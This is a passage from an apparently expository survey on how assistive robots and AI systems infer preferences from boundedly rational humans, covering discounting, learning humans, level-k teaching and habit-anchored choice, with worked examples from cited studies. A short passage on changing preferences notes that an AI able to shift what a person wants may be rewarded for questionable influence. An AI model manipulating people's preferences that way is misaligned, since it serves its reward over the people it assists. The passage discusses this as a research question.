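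Allowing for noise doesn't solve the problem. If the robot assumes a far-sighted quantal-response human with β = 1, then after one observation it gives x = 3 a probability of 16 per cent. It therefore expects x to be about 0.90 and still takes the 1. After ten such observations, the probability is below one in ten million. More data make the robot more confident in the wrong answer because it treats the repeated effects of a single bias as independent errors.

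Choices made well in advance can reveal the difference. If both rewards are ten steps further away, the hyperbolic discounter values them at 1/21 and 3/25, or about 0.05 and 0.12, so she prefers to wait for the larger one. If x were 0.5, she would prefer the shorter delay no matter how far away both rewards were. The test doesn't work on someone with a short fixed look-ahead, because they see neither reward.

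Whether the robot should correct for impatience at all is a separate question. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat the discount factor γ as part of a person's preferences, while in reinforcement learning it also keeps infinite sums finite, and programmers often set it as a tuning parameter. A programmer who sets γ for convenience and then runs IRL is also assuming how patient the person is.

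### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans and colleagues had a program infer the bias along with the preferences. They note that a model could predict the behaviour of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit, and still be wrong about what she values. Their program compared many combinations of rewards, beliefs about the world, noise, discount strength and type of planner (naive, sophisticated or non-discounting). It used Bayes' rule to calculate how well each combination explained a few walks around a small grid of restaurants.

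In one walk, a person heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. The program inferred that she was either very erratic or a naive discounter who only slightly preferred the café, since she gave in. In another walk, a person takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop. A sophisticated discounter might do this to avoid temptation. But if a noodle shop on the longer route was closed, she might also have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The program did not rule out either explanation.

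The program was then given three walks by the same person, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, whereas a version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts. Of 50 people who judged the same walks, 54 per cent (±7 points) chose the café. That is close to an even split, but simply counting visits would have favoured the donut shop. In another experiment, 120 people who had seen earlier evidence that the walker liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of both the direct and the roundabout walk. A different group, who had not seen that evidence, more often explained the walks by false beliefs or ordinary preferences, as did the program.

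These experiments test whether the program reasons as people do. They can't test whether it recovers anyone's real preferences, because the walkers were imaginary. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

Skalse and Abate prove that some ambiguity about a person's rewards would remain even if the robot knew exactly how she discounts and could watch her forever. Suppose she halves the value of a reward one step away. She then values a reward of 0.8 now and a reward of 1.6 a step later equally, so the robot can't tell from her choices which of the two an option gives. A robot that weighs both steps equally should prefer a sure reward of 1 to the 0.8, but not to the 1.6. The theorem holds in nearly every environment with a bounded length, whenever the robot and the person put different weights on the next step. But it covers one environment at a time and allows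 any reward function. A robot that knew which reward functions were plausible, or watched her in several environments, could rule some out.

Getting the discount function slightly wrong can matter too. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that an IRL algorithm needs the exact discount factor to guarantee the right optimal policy, but adds that a nearly right factor presumably gives a similar policy. However, Skalse and Abate (2024) find in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. The risk is greatest when large gains and losses nearly cancel. For example, an option with a reward of −100 now and 202 one step later is worth 1 to someone who weights the next step at 0.5, but −1.02 to someone who weights it at 0.49.

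Data on real choices may not be enough to estimate the weights that precisely. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies sophisticated people who give extra weight to the present. It finds that their choices usually determine the discount factors in principle, but the factors are hard to estimate precisely. The method relies on circumstances that change future rewards without changing present ones, and these capture preference reversals poorly.

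A robot that recognises a preference reversal still needs to know its cause before it can help. *Myopia and Discounting* shows that poor foresight can produce reversals without weak self-control. People whose reversals come from poor foresight have no wish to bind themselves in advance, so a robot could help them by giving them better forecasts but not by restricting their later choices. They also discount the future less when they have more experience or more time to think, so a discount parameter k that a robot estimates from their hurried choices may not fit their considered ones.

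People with a self-control problem can do worse if they foresee it. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* analyses an activity that a person must do exactly once. When the activity is unpleasant and its reward comes later, naive people, who don't foresee their self-control problem, put it off, and foresight reduces the delay. When the reward is immediate, people act too soon, and foresight makes them act even sooner, because someone who expects to give in tomorrow has less reason to hold out today. An assistant that only warned a person about her future weakness could therefore lead her to give in sooner.

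### Humans who have to find out what they like

In the assistive multi-armed bandit of Chan and colleagues, the human has to discover θ by trying N arms, or slot machines, with unknown average payments. In each round she asks for an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and she sees the robot's choice and the resulting payment. The robot never sees the payment, so it has to use her requests to infer what she has learned. Regret here is the shortfall relative to always pulling the best arm.

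If the human already knew the best arm and asked for it more often than any other, the robot could pull the arm she had requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the total regret would then stay finite however long the game lasted. No learner can match this, even one that sees the payments directly, because the regret of the best learning strategies grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

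The same robot can fail badly with someone who is still learning. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives a reward of 1 four times in five and nothing otherwise. A greedy learner always asks for the arm that has done best so far, so if the better arm gives nothing on its first trial, she goes back to the safe arm. The robot copies her favourite, and the pair may never try the better arm again. Chan and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability, and that the pair then loses reward in every later round.

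The robot can fix this by exploring on her behalf. It keeps trying every arm, though less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm she has requested most often. The average regret then falls to zero, provided that she most often requests the arm with the best record.

A human who learns better alone isn't always easier for a robot to help. A human who stays with an arm after it pays 1 and switches after it pays 0 learns poorly alone, because she keeps abandoning good arms after bad luck. But the robot can infer from her next request exactly what the last pull paid, so it can run the best known bandit strategy as if it saw the payments itself. More generally, if the robot chooses a wrong arm out of N with probability at most f, the human's requests must carry at least (1 − f)log₂N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best.

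### Assuming the wrong way of learning

Chan and colleagues tested this with four arms, 50 rounds and five simulated learners:

- The ε-greedy learner asks for the arm with the best average so far, except for a random choice a tenth of the time.
- Win-stay-lose-shift is the poor learner just described.
- Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best, given what she has seen.
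- The upper-credible-limit learner favours arms that might plausibly be good, with some noise. Psychologists have used it as a model of people.
- The Gittins index is the optimal strategy when the game has no end and later rewards count for less.

They also included an informed human who knows the best arm but sometimes chooses at random. They trained a robot for each type and then paired every robot with every human. Each entry is the change in total reward compared with having no robot.

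| Actual human | Robot expects ε-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson | Upper credible limit | Gittins | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
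| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Informed | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

With the right model, the robot helped every learner except the Gittins one, who was already close to optimal. It harmed her because its training was imperfect, since a robot could have avoided the harm by copying her requests. The win-stay-lose-shift learner gained the most. Her regret with a robot that had the right model was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner.

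A robot that assumed the human already knew the best arm made things worse for four of the five learners. After only five requests, its estimate of the payments was worse than its initial guess for three of the learners. A robot that recognised the human was learning but assumed the wrong learning rule did harm in 11 of 20 cases. Chan and colleagues write that the robot trained for the Gittins learner hurts performance "across the board", but their figures show that it helped one learner by 0.74. The robot trained for the ε-greedy learner was the safest choice because it helped every learner except the Gittins learner.

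In a variant where the robot decides each round whether it or the human acts, the trained robot first tried arms for the human, then watched what she chose, and finally pulled the arm it estimated to be best. A robot trained with the informed human skipped the first stage. The simulations strongly support modelling the human as learning, but they can't show which learning rule to assume for real people.

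*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what a robot could learn just by watching a human who is still learning what she wants. It first assumes only that her average regret falls to zero. Her latest action is then a good guide to what is best, but the robot may learn nothing about her other preferences. For instance, if she always chooses the same action, she might value only that one or like all of them equally. If she instead settles into quantal-response choice with a known β, the robot can work out the whole reward function, up to a constant, from how often she chooses each action. This is possible because her choices stay noisy, as with the coffee drinker in the previous section. The paper leaves open how much more a robot could learn by acting as well as watching.

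### Preferences that form or change along the way

The bandit's rewards exist before the human discovers them, but some preferences may form only during the interaction. *DimSteer* (2026) draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic's argument that people often construct their preferences from the options they encounter. In its example, a writer doesn't know she wants a warmer or more direct message until she sees that the message could vary in that way. The system therefore shows her possible dimensions of style as controls, so she can recognise what she wants without having to name it first.

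*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains language models for the same situation. The simulated user has a hierarchy of intentions but can express only those she has discovered, and the model earns reward when its replies help her discover more. On writing and drawing tasks, the trained models scored over 10 per cent higher and shortened conversations by up to 40 per cent. The simulation still fixes the hidden intentions in advance, so it is closer to the bandit than to Slovic's account.

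*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) tests an assistant with students whose preference changes partway through a conversation, either from a direct style to an interactive one or the reverse. The assistant had been trained only on conversations with fixed preferences and could not react until one turn after the switch. It still won 55 per cent of comparisons for one direction of change and 56 per cent for the other against an assistant that kept to the old style. It won 43 per cent against an assistant that knew of the switch in advance.

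Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a more general guarantee for repeated assistance games in which θ may change every round. If the sequence of preferences doesn't depend on what the players do, both players can use learning rules that together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, less a shortfall per round that shrinks to zero. But the human's learning rule is demanding, because she has to work out a plan for both players from all her past preferences and then follow her half of it.

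The guarantee fails if preferences can depend on earlier play. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the human can send only two signals, and each round is worth at most one point. An adversary who chooses each preference after seeing the players' past behaviour can make them lose at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play. This is a worst case, because real preferences change with experience but aren't chosen to defeat the assistant. Still, it rules out a guarantee that holds for every way preferences might depend on earlier play.

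If an assistant can change what a person wants, it is also unclear which preferences it should serve. Suppose a person now values an evening of reading at 2 and an evening of videos at 1, but after a week of videos would value reading at 1 and videos at 3. The assistant should show her videos if it serves her later preferences, but not if it serves her present ones. An ordinary assistance game avoids the question by keeping the person's preferences, θ, fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the usual decision model so that the reward function can change under the AI's influence, and argues that existing alignment techniques may then reward questionable influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) separates the AI's actions from the way designers have it present information and ask for input, because both can shift a person's preferences but only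 the actions come from the AI's learned policy.

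## Humans and robots that reason a limited number of steps about each other

A person can only teach a robot well if she can predict how it will interpret her actions, and the robot learns most from her if it realises that she is teaching. Each could then consider what the other expects, what the other expects them to expect, and so on without end, but real people stop after a few steps. Economists describe where they stop with the level-k model. A level-0 player does not think about the other players. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on.

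The standard example is the beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. Players who reasoned without limit would all pick 0. In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran this game with 72 students, whose suggested numbers averaged about 37. Each student also wrote a message to persuade a teammate, which let the researchers see the reasoning behind the number. They classified 11 of the 72 as level-0.

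The model's predictions depend on what level-0 players do, which people can misjudge. In the beauty contest, the students' beliefs about level-0 players roughly matched what those players chose. In another game, each player picks one of ten boxes marked 11 to 20, receives the amount on it, and earns a bonus of 20 if her box is immediately to the left of her opponent's. Only 12 of the 31 students whom Wang and colleagues classified as level-0 in this game chose the box marked 20, although theorists usually assume that level-0 players do so. The other students also misjudged what these players would do. A person who teaches a robot could similarly misjudge how a simple learner will interpret her.

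Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, measured how many steps people reason when they choose a plan for a whole interaction. Their 394 students played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which two players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to exploit the other. The researchers recorded the students' strategies and their beliefs about others' strategies, because players who reason a different number of steps can choose the same strategy. For example, one student might always defect because she expects others to choose at random, and another because she expects them always to defect.

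In the first game, 15 per cent of the students fitted only level 1, 20 per cent fitted only level 2 and 35 per cent fitted both. In the last game, 8 per cent fitted only level 1, 33 per cent fitted only level 2 and 26 per cent fitted both. People therefore seem to reason further with experience, although about a third of the students fitted neither level in each of these games.

### From the literal human to the pragmatic robot

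The level-0 player in an assistance game is usually the literal human. She doesn't act at random, as level-0 players do in many economic models, but she ignores the robot. The literal robot responds best to her, the pedagogic human responds to the literal robot, and the pragmatic robot responds best to the pedagogic human. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, number these players differently from Lazarski and Fisac:

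| Player | Responds to | Milli and Dragan | Lazarski and Fisac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal human | Her goal alone | H₀ | H0 |
| Literal robot | Literal human | R₀ | R1 |
| Pedagogic human | Literal robot | H₁ | H2 |
| Pragmatic robot | Pedagogic human | R₁ | R3 |

Lazarski and Fisac number the levels as economists do, so the pedagogic human is a level-2 player. She assumes that the robot is literal. If the robot is pragmatic, her assumption is wrong, although her lessons may still work on it.

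Fisac and colleagues avoid this mismatch by solving for both players at once, which gives what they call a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. The human takes into account how each action will affect the robot's belief, then chooses noisily according to the resulting values. The robot updates its belief using the probabilities of those choices. The benefit depends on how noisy her choices are. With four recipes and β = 2.5, the equilibrium pair cooked the right dish 70 per cent of the time and the literal pair 38 per cent. At β = 1, where her choices are noisier, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent.

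An equilibrium also requires the players to settle on the same code when several would work, as in the lava example. Level-k reasoning removes this ambiguity because it starts from what a literal human would do and builds each further step on that.

### Which mistake about the human is worse

A robot can misjudge the human in two ways. It can take a teacher literally, or it can look for lessons in the actions of someone who is not teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake never leaves the pair with more than the first. Write U(H, R) for what a human with policy H and a robot with policy R earn together. Then

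U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the robot's best response to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with the robot R₀.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the robot's best response to H₀.

The result holds in every game with a shared reward and allows for a good deal of human error. The robot must respond optimally to the human it assumes, but the human's teaching only has to earn at least as much with a literal robot as her literal behaviour would.

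The ranking implies that a literal robot is the cautious choice. Both robots have their worst result with a literal human, and the literal robot's is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's. But the ranking doesn't determine which robot will do better on average. That depends on how many people teach and on the sizes of the gaps between the ranked results, which can be zero. In the paperclips game, the literal and pragmatic robots reply to each batch in the same way, so the human does equally well with either.

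The assumption that she improves can also fail. In the paperclips game, the human who made one of each across the middle third of the range was teaching, but she earned less than a literal human.

Noise can have the same effect. Suppose there are two goals with a signal for each, and a literal human gives the right signal 90 per cent of the time. After seeing a signal, the literal robot gives the matching goal a probability of 0.9. Now suppose a noisy teacher chooses each signal in proportion to the robot's resulting belief in her goal, raised to the power α. At α = 1 she also gives the right signal 90 per cent of the time. At α = ½ the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so she gives it only 75 per cent of the time, and the robot guesses her goal correctly less often than if she had not tried to teach. At α = 1.2 she gives it 93 per cent of the time.

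This teacher comes from a standard model of conversation in which speakers and listeners take turns reasoning about each other. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020) shows that each step of the model increases the sum of the randomness of the speaker's choices and α times the expected usefulness of what she says. A listener's step can't reduce the usefulness, but a speaker's step can, because the gain in randomness can outweigh the loss of usefulness in the sum. This refutes researchers' conjecture that further reasoning always makes communication more useful. The middle inequality in the ranking can fail in this way.

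### Demonstrations from sixty people

Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on demonstrations from 60 people, which Ho and colleagues had collected for an earlier study. Each person moved through small grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The grids had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the person 2 points per step, which made eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would see their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. People in this group more often visited several safe colours or walked in loops over safe tiles.

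The literal robot assumed that people chose noisily according to the value of each move. The pragmatic robot assumed that they also valued any increase in a literal robot's belief in the true reward function. Milli and Dragan used settings for both models that earlier work had fitted to the human demonstrations, and measured how often each robot's best guess was right.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, though this difference was not statistically significant. With ideal simulated teachers, the pragmatic robot had done better.

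One explanation is that some people asked to teach do so only some of the time, or not at all. The pedagogic model fit 70.0 per cent of the teaching group better than the literal model did, while the literal model fit better for 89.7 per cent of the other group. When simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model 70 per cent of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's barely changed. Milli and Dragan also simulated people who mixed literal and pedagogic moves. The pragmatic robot was right 97 per cent of the time if everyone mixed them equally, and 90 per cent of the time if each person had their own mixture, estimated from the data.

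This can't be the whole explanation, because a pragmatic robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the pedagogic model in other, unidentified ways that harmed the pragmatic robot more. Having the pragmatic robot assume a mixture predicted people's moves much better but did not help, because a model that is better at predicting actions can be worse at inferring goals.

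The experiment is good evidence that this model of teaching is fragile, but weaker evidence against pragmatic robots in general. The participants believed they were teaching another person, and the test scored the robots' guesses instead of the help they gave. The participants also prepared their demonstrations without seeing any response, whereas someone working beside a robot can see that it has misunderstood her and try something else.

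### A literal robot that nobody can correct

Lazarski and Fisac argue for the pragmatic robot with a game in which the literal robot makes some goals unreachable. A human and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human places the third and the robot the fourth. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct placement earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

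Let b be the robot's initial belief that she wants the wide shape. A literal human who wants the wide shape always places her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, both positions are equally good, so she chooses each half the time. After seeing her place a block at the side, the literal robot's belief in the wide shape is therefore

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

Lazarski and Fisac call this the robot's inference ceiling. It already assumes that she never makes mistakes, so expecting her to be more rational can't raise it. More generally, suppose k actions are optimal for her goal, and all of them are among the m actions that are optimal for the only alternative goal. If she takes one of the k, the ceiling is mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). It stays below 1 because a literal human with the other goal might have taken the same action.

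The robot should place its own block at the side only if its belief in the wide shape is above ½. The ceiling is above ½ only when 4b > 1 + b, which means b > 1/3. If b is lower and the person places her block at the side, the robot puts its own on top. If she places hers on top, the robot concludes that she wants the tall shape and puts its own at the side. Either way they build the tall shape, so a person who wants the wide one cannot get it, however well she understands the robot.

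A pragmatic robot expects a person who wants the tall shape to place her block on top, so it takes a block at the side as a request for the wide shape. If the human is pedagogic, the robot therefore builds the right shape from any starting belief strictly between 0 and 1.

When b is below 1/3 and the literal robot never errs, the teacher gains nothing by using this code, because both of her actions earn 0 if she wants the wide shape and 2 if she wants the tall one. Lazarski and Fisac break the tie by having her imagine a literal robot that sometimes errs. This robot seldom errs after a block on top, which makes it certain of the tall shape, but errs more often after a block at the side, which leaves it less certain. A teacher who wants the tall shape therefore places her block on top to avoid mistakes, and one who wants the wide shape places hers at the side because a mistake would help her.

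The strength of this motive depends on how noisy she thinks the robot is. When b is 0.2 and the imagined robot chooses by the quantal-response rule with a rationality parameter of 1, it errs 34 per cent of the time after a side block and 12 per cent of the time after a top block. A person who wants the tall shape then gains 0.44 by placing her block on top. If the imagined robot's parameter is 10, she gains only 0.0025. The pragmatic robot is right to read a side block as a request for the wide shape only if people who want the tall shape seldom place a block at the side. That requires the human's own β to be above about 2.7 when the imagined robot's parameter is 1, and above about 545 when it is 10.

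Lazarski and Fisac derive this exponential growth and point out that a perfectly rational human acts on any advantage, however small. Real people ignore very small advantages, so they would teach in this game only if they had a noticeable motive or a habit of giving clear signals.

### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fisac prove that the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot reach the joint optimum, with no further steps of reasoning, in games that meet two conditions:

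- **Separate signals.** For each goal, the actions that a pedagogic human finds best are not best for her under any other goal.
- **No cost.** Each of these actions, followed by the best reply from a robot that knows the goal, earns as much as the pair could have earned had the robot known the goal from the start.

The theorem holds because, under the first condition, a perfectly rational teacher's action identifies her goal, so the robot becomes certain of it. Under the second, the pair loses nothing by using that action, so they earn as much as a fully informed pair, which is the most any pair can earn. The theorem also covers the rest of the game, since the players can then follow the best plan for a known goal. Checking the conditions takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, which is far faster than solving most assistance games.

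A version of the paperclips game in which θ can only be 0, ½ or 1 meets both conditions. The teacher makes two staples at θ = 0, one of each at ½ and two paperclips at 1, so her choice identifies θ, and making one of each at ½ doesn't reduce her immediate reward. If θ can also be 0.49, both conditions fail. The teacher makes one of each at 0.49 as well as at ½, so her choice no longer identifies θ, and at 0.49 it gives her 0.02 less immediate reward than making two staples would.

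The first condition also requires at least as many actions as goals. A person can't single out one of the many possible Minecraft houses by placing one block. The theorem therefore suits short exchanges about a few alternatives. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work signals that only narrow down the goal.

### How many people have to teach

The block game meets both conditions, so it is a favourable test for the pragmatic robot. The table below shows what each pair earns when b = 0.2. The last column weights the wide shape by 0.2 and the tall shape by 0.8.

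| Human | Robot | Wants the wide shape | Wants the tall shape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. The last row contains a 1 because a literal human who wants the tall shape places her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then completes the wide shape, which earns nothing.

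With a teacher, the pragmatic robot earns 0.4 more than the literal one. With a literal human it earns 0.4 less. It therefore does better on average only if more than half of people teach. For any b below 1/3, the literal robot earns 2(1 − b) with either kind of human. The pragmatic robot earns 2 with a teacher and 2b + (1 − b) = 1 + b with a literal human. If a share q of people teach, the pragmatic robot does at least as well when

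2q + (1 + b)(1 − q) ≥ 2(1 − b),

which simplifies to

q ≥ (1 − 3b)/(1 − b).

The share of people who must teach for the pragmatic robot to do better is 78 per cent at b = 0.1, 50 per cent at b = 0.2 and 14 per cent at b = 0.3. Above b = 1/3, the two robots act identically. If 70 per cent of people taught, as the best-fitting models suggested for the group asked to teach, the pragmatic robot would do better when b was between about 0.13 and 1/3. People who aren't asked to teach might do so less often.

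A robot that knew q could combine the two interpretations, but in this game it would only match whichever simple robot does better. After a block at the side, its belief in the wide shape would be b/(b + ½(1 − b)(1 − q)), which exceeds ½ when q is above the same threshold, so it would always act as the better simple robot does.

Learning whether a particular person teaches is also slow, because literal and pedagogic humans act alike whenever they want the wide shape, and half the time when they want the tall one. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a negotiation game in which level-0 and level-2 players always make the same proposal, so an observer could never tell them apart.

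Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome even if its model of them is wrong. The block game supports this, though unexpectedly, because the pragmatic robot always places its block at the side, whatever the human does. Both shapes need a block there, so the human's block decides which shape they build. When b is below 1/3, the literal robot responds to her choice in a way that cancels it.

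The two robots also differ in who loses. With the literal robot, everyone who wants the less common shape gets the wrong one and can't prevent it. With the pragmatic robot, the only people who lose are those who want the common shape and place their block at the side. They could avoid the loss by placing their block on top if they knew that the robot would put its own block at the side.

But the same control means that the human's mistakes can reduce what the pair earns. If a teacher places her block wrongly with probability ε, she and the pragmatic robot earn 2(1 − ε) on average. With the literal robot, she earns an average of 1.6 at b = 0.2 however often she errs, because her choice has no effect. The pragmatic robot is therefore better only if she errs less than a fifth of the time. The argument for using it is strongest when people know how it will respond, but there is little evidence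 that they do, since Lazarski and Fisac tested their method only in computation.

### Twelve people and two robots

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which twelve people cooked with virtual robots of both kinds. The robots didn't know which recipe the person had to make. There were three ingredients and two turns, and the robot moved first in each turn. Each participant played once with each robot at each level of difficulty, from two possible recipes to five. The researchers told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could.

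Across all levels, the pragmatic robot's advantage was marginal (p = 0.08). The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but with five the pragmatic robot was significantly more successful. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one explained she had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests people may teach by default when they know a robot has to learn.

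The study is too small to be conclusive. The clear advantage in performance comes from 12 games with each robot, all at the hardest level. Ten participants had a technical background, and ten were men. Telling people which robot was built to expect teaching may have prompted them to teach, and the labels may have influenced their ratings. Malik and colleagues call the study "very preliminary" and note that the short task may have made teaching easier, but they also describe the results as strong evidence for the pragmatic robot.

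The results don't necessarily conflict with the grid experiment. The pilot participants chose from a few ingredients and had a partner that acted on their choices, while the demonstrators had to plan a whole route for a learner they never saw. Neither experiment shows how people behave when nobody has explained to them how the robot learns.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

People who use the same assistant repeatedly can learn by trial how it will interpret them, so they don't have to work it out in advance. In the repeated games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the assistant replies to the human's action in every round and, unlike the robot in the original assistance game, sees how much reward the round earned. It still doesn't know the human's preference, so it can't tell what another reply would have earned.

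Searching directly for the best pair of policies is impractical. With ten preferences, three human actions and three replies, there are 3¹⁰ × 3³, or about 1.6 million, pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. If the human knows how the assistant will reply to each of her actions, she is choosing among a few combinations of action and reply, as she chose among the three totals in the paperclips game. The problem is then to find the menu with the highest total value, summed over preferences, when the human picks the best item for each preference.

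Adding an item to a menu helps less when the menu is already long. Known algorithms for problems with such diminishing returns can guarantee 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63 per cent, hence the guarantee in the previous section.

The players also have to coordinate without a central planner. In the proposed solution, the human plans for both of them but rarely changes the plan, so the assistant has time to adapt to each new one. The assistant doesn't know the plan. For each human action, it runs a separate learning rule that tracks which reply has recently earned the most. It doesn't need a model of how far the human reasons.

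Learning this way is slow. Over T rounds, the average shortfall per round from the guaranteed 63 per cent shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets her announce a new plan through a sequence of actions, halving it takes only four times as many. Agreeing on a code therefore speeds up learning as well as settling which of several conventions to use.

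Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 1 − 1/e in all such games unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. In some of these games, the human has k buttons that only send signals, and the assistant has many tools, each of which satisfies some of her possible wishes. The best pair assigns a tool to each button so that the k tools together satisfy as many wishes as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and computer scientists already knew that doing better than 1 − 1/e on it is intractable in the worst case.

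The guarantee and the hardness result both concern worst cases, so they are not very informative about small games. If the rewards in the block game are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the theorem requires, the literal pair at b = 0.2 earns 90 per cent of the optimum without learning anything about each other. The hardness result doesn't rule out finding the best pair with an algorithm in a game that small. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players can learn at the faster rate without first agreeing on a code, and how to extend the method to long interactions in which the preference stays fixed.

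## Humans who stay close to a default or habit

In the quantal-response model, a person who makes no effort to choose well picks at random, but real people who aren't paying attention usually do what they did last time. The prior-anchored human has a default policy q, the probability of each action when she makes no effort. She departs from it only as far as the gain is worth the effort.

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, measure the effort by how far her actual choice probabilities p diverge from the default. If U(a) is the value of action a, she chooses p to maximise

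Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/κ) Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. The parameter κ (kappa) sets the weight given to effort, which is small when κ is large. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the logarithm from three assumptions about the effort of steering towards an outcome: it depends only on how probable the outcome was beforehand, it is higher for less probable outcomes, and it adds up over successive steps. Only a multiple of −log(probability) satisfies all three.

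To find the best p, set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero, using a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1:

U(a) − (1/κ)(log(p(a)/q(a)) + 1) − λ = 0.

So log(p(a)/q(a)) equals κU(a) plus a constant that is the same for every action, and

p(a) = q(a) exp(κU(a)) / Σ q(a′) exp(κU(a′)).

When κ is zero, she follows the default, and as κ grows, her choices approach the optimal one. If the default q is uniform, it cancels, leaving the quantal-response formula with β = κ. If the default gives an action zero probability, she never takes it, however good it is.

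Suppose someone has toast nine days in ten and porridge on the tenth when she isn't thinking about breakfast. She would enjoy porridge one unit more than toast, and κ is 1. When she does think about it, the odds of toast to porridge are 0.9 to 0.1 × e, so she has toast 77 per cent of the time.

In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and colleagues (2015) describe a simple search that produces exactly these probabilities. An option comes to mind with its default probability, and she accepts it with probability exp(κ(U − U*)), where U* is the value of the best option. If she rejects it, the process repeats. In this example, she accepts porridge whenever she thinks of it and accepts toast 37 per cent of the times she thinks of it, and she considers 2.3 options on average. If κ were 3, she would consider 6.9 options on average and have porridge 69 per cent of the time.

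The model also avoids the flaw that Bobu and colleagues found in the quantal-response rule, provided that q makes similar options share probability. For example, if the default is to go left round an obstacle half the time, adding two near-copies of the right-hand route splits the right-hand half into thirds and leaves the chance of going left at 50 per cent. Ortega and colleagues show that the effort of choosing doesn't change either.

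### Reading habit as preference

A robot that assumes a quantal-response human works out values from the logarithms of her choice frequencies. If she is in fact prior-anchored, the value it infers for each action is

U(a) + log q(a)/κ,

up to a constant. The robot has added her habit to her preferences.

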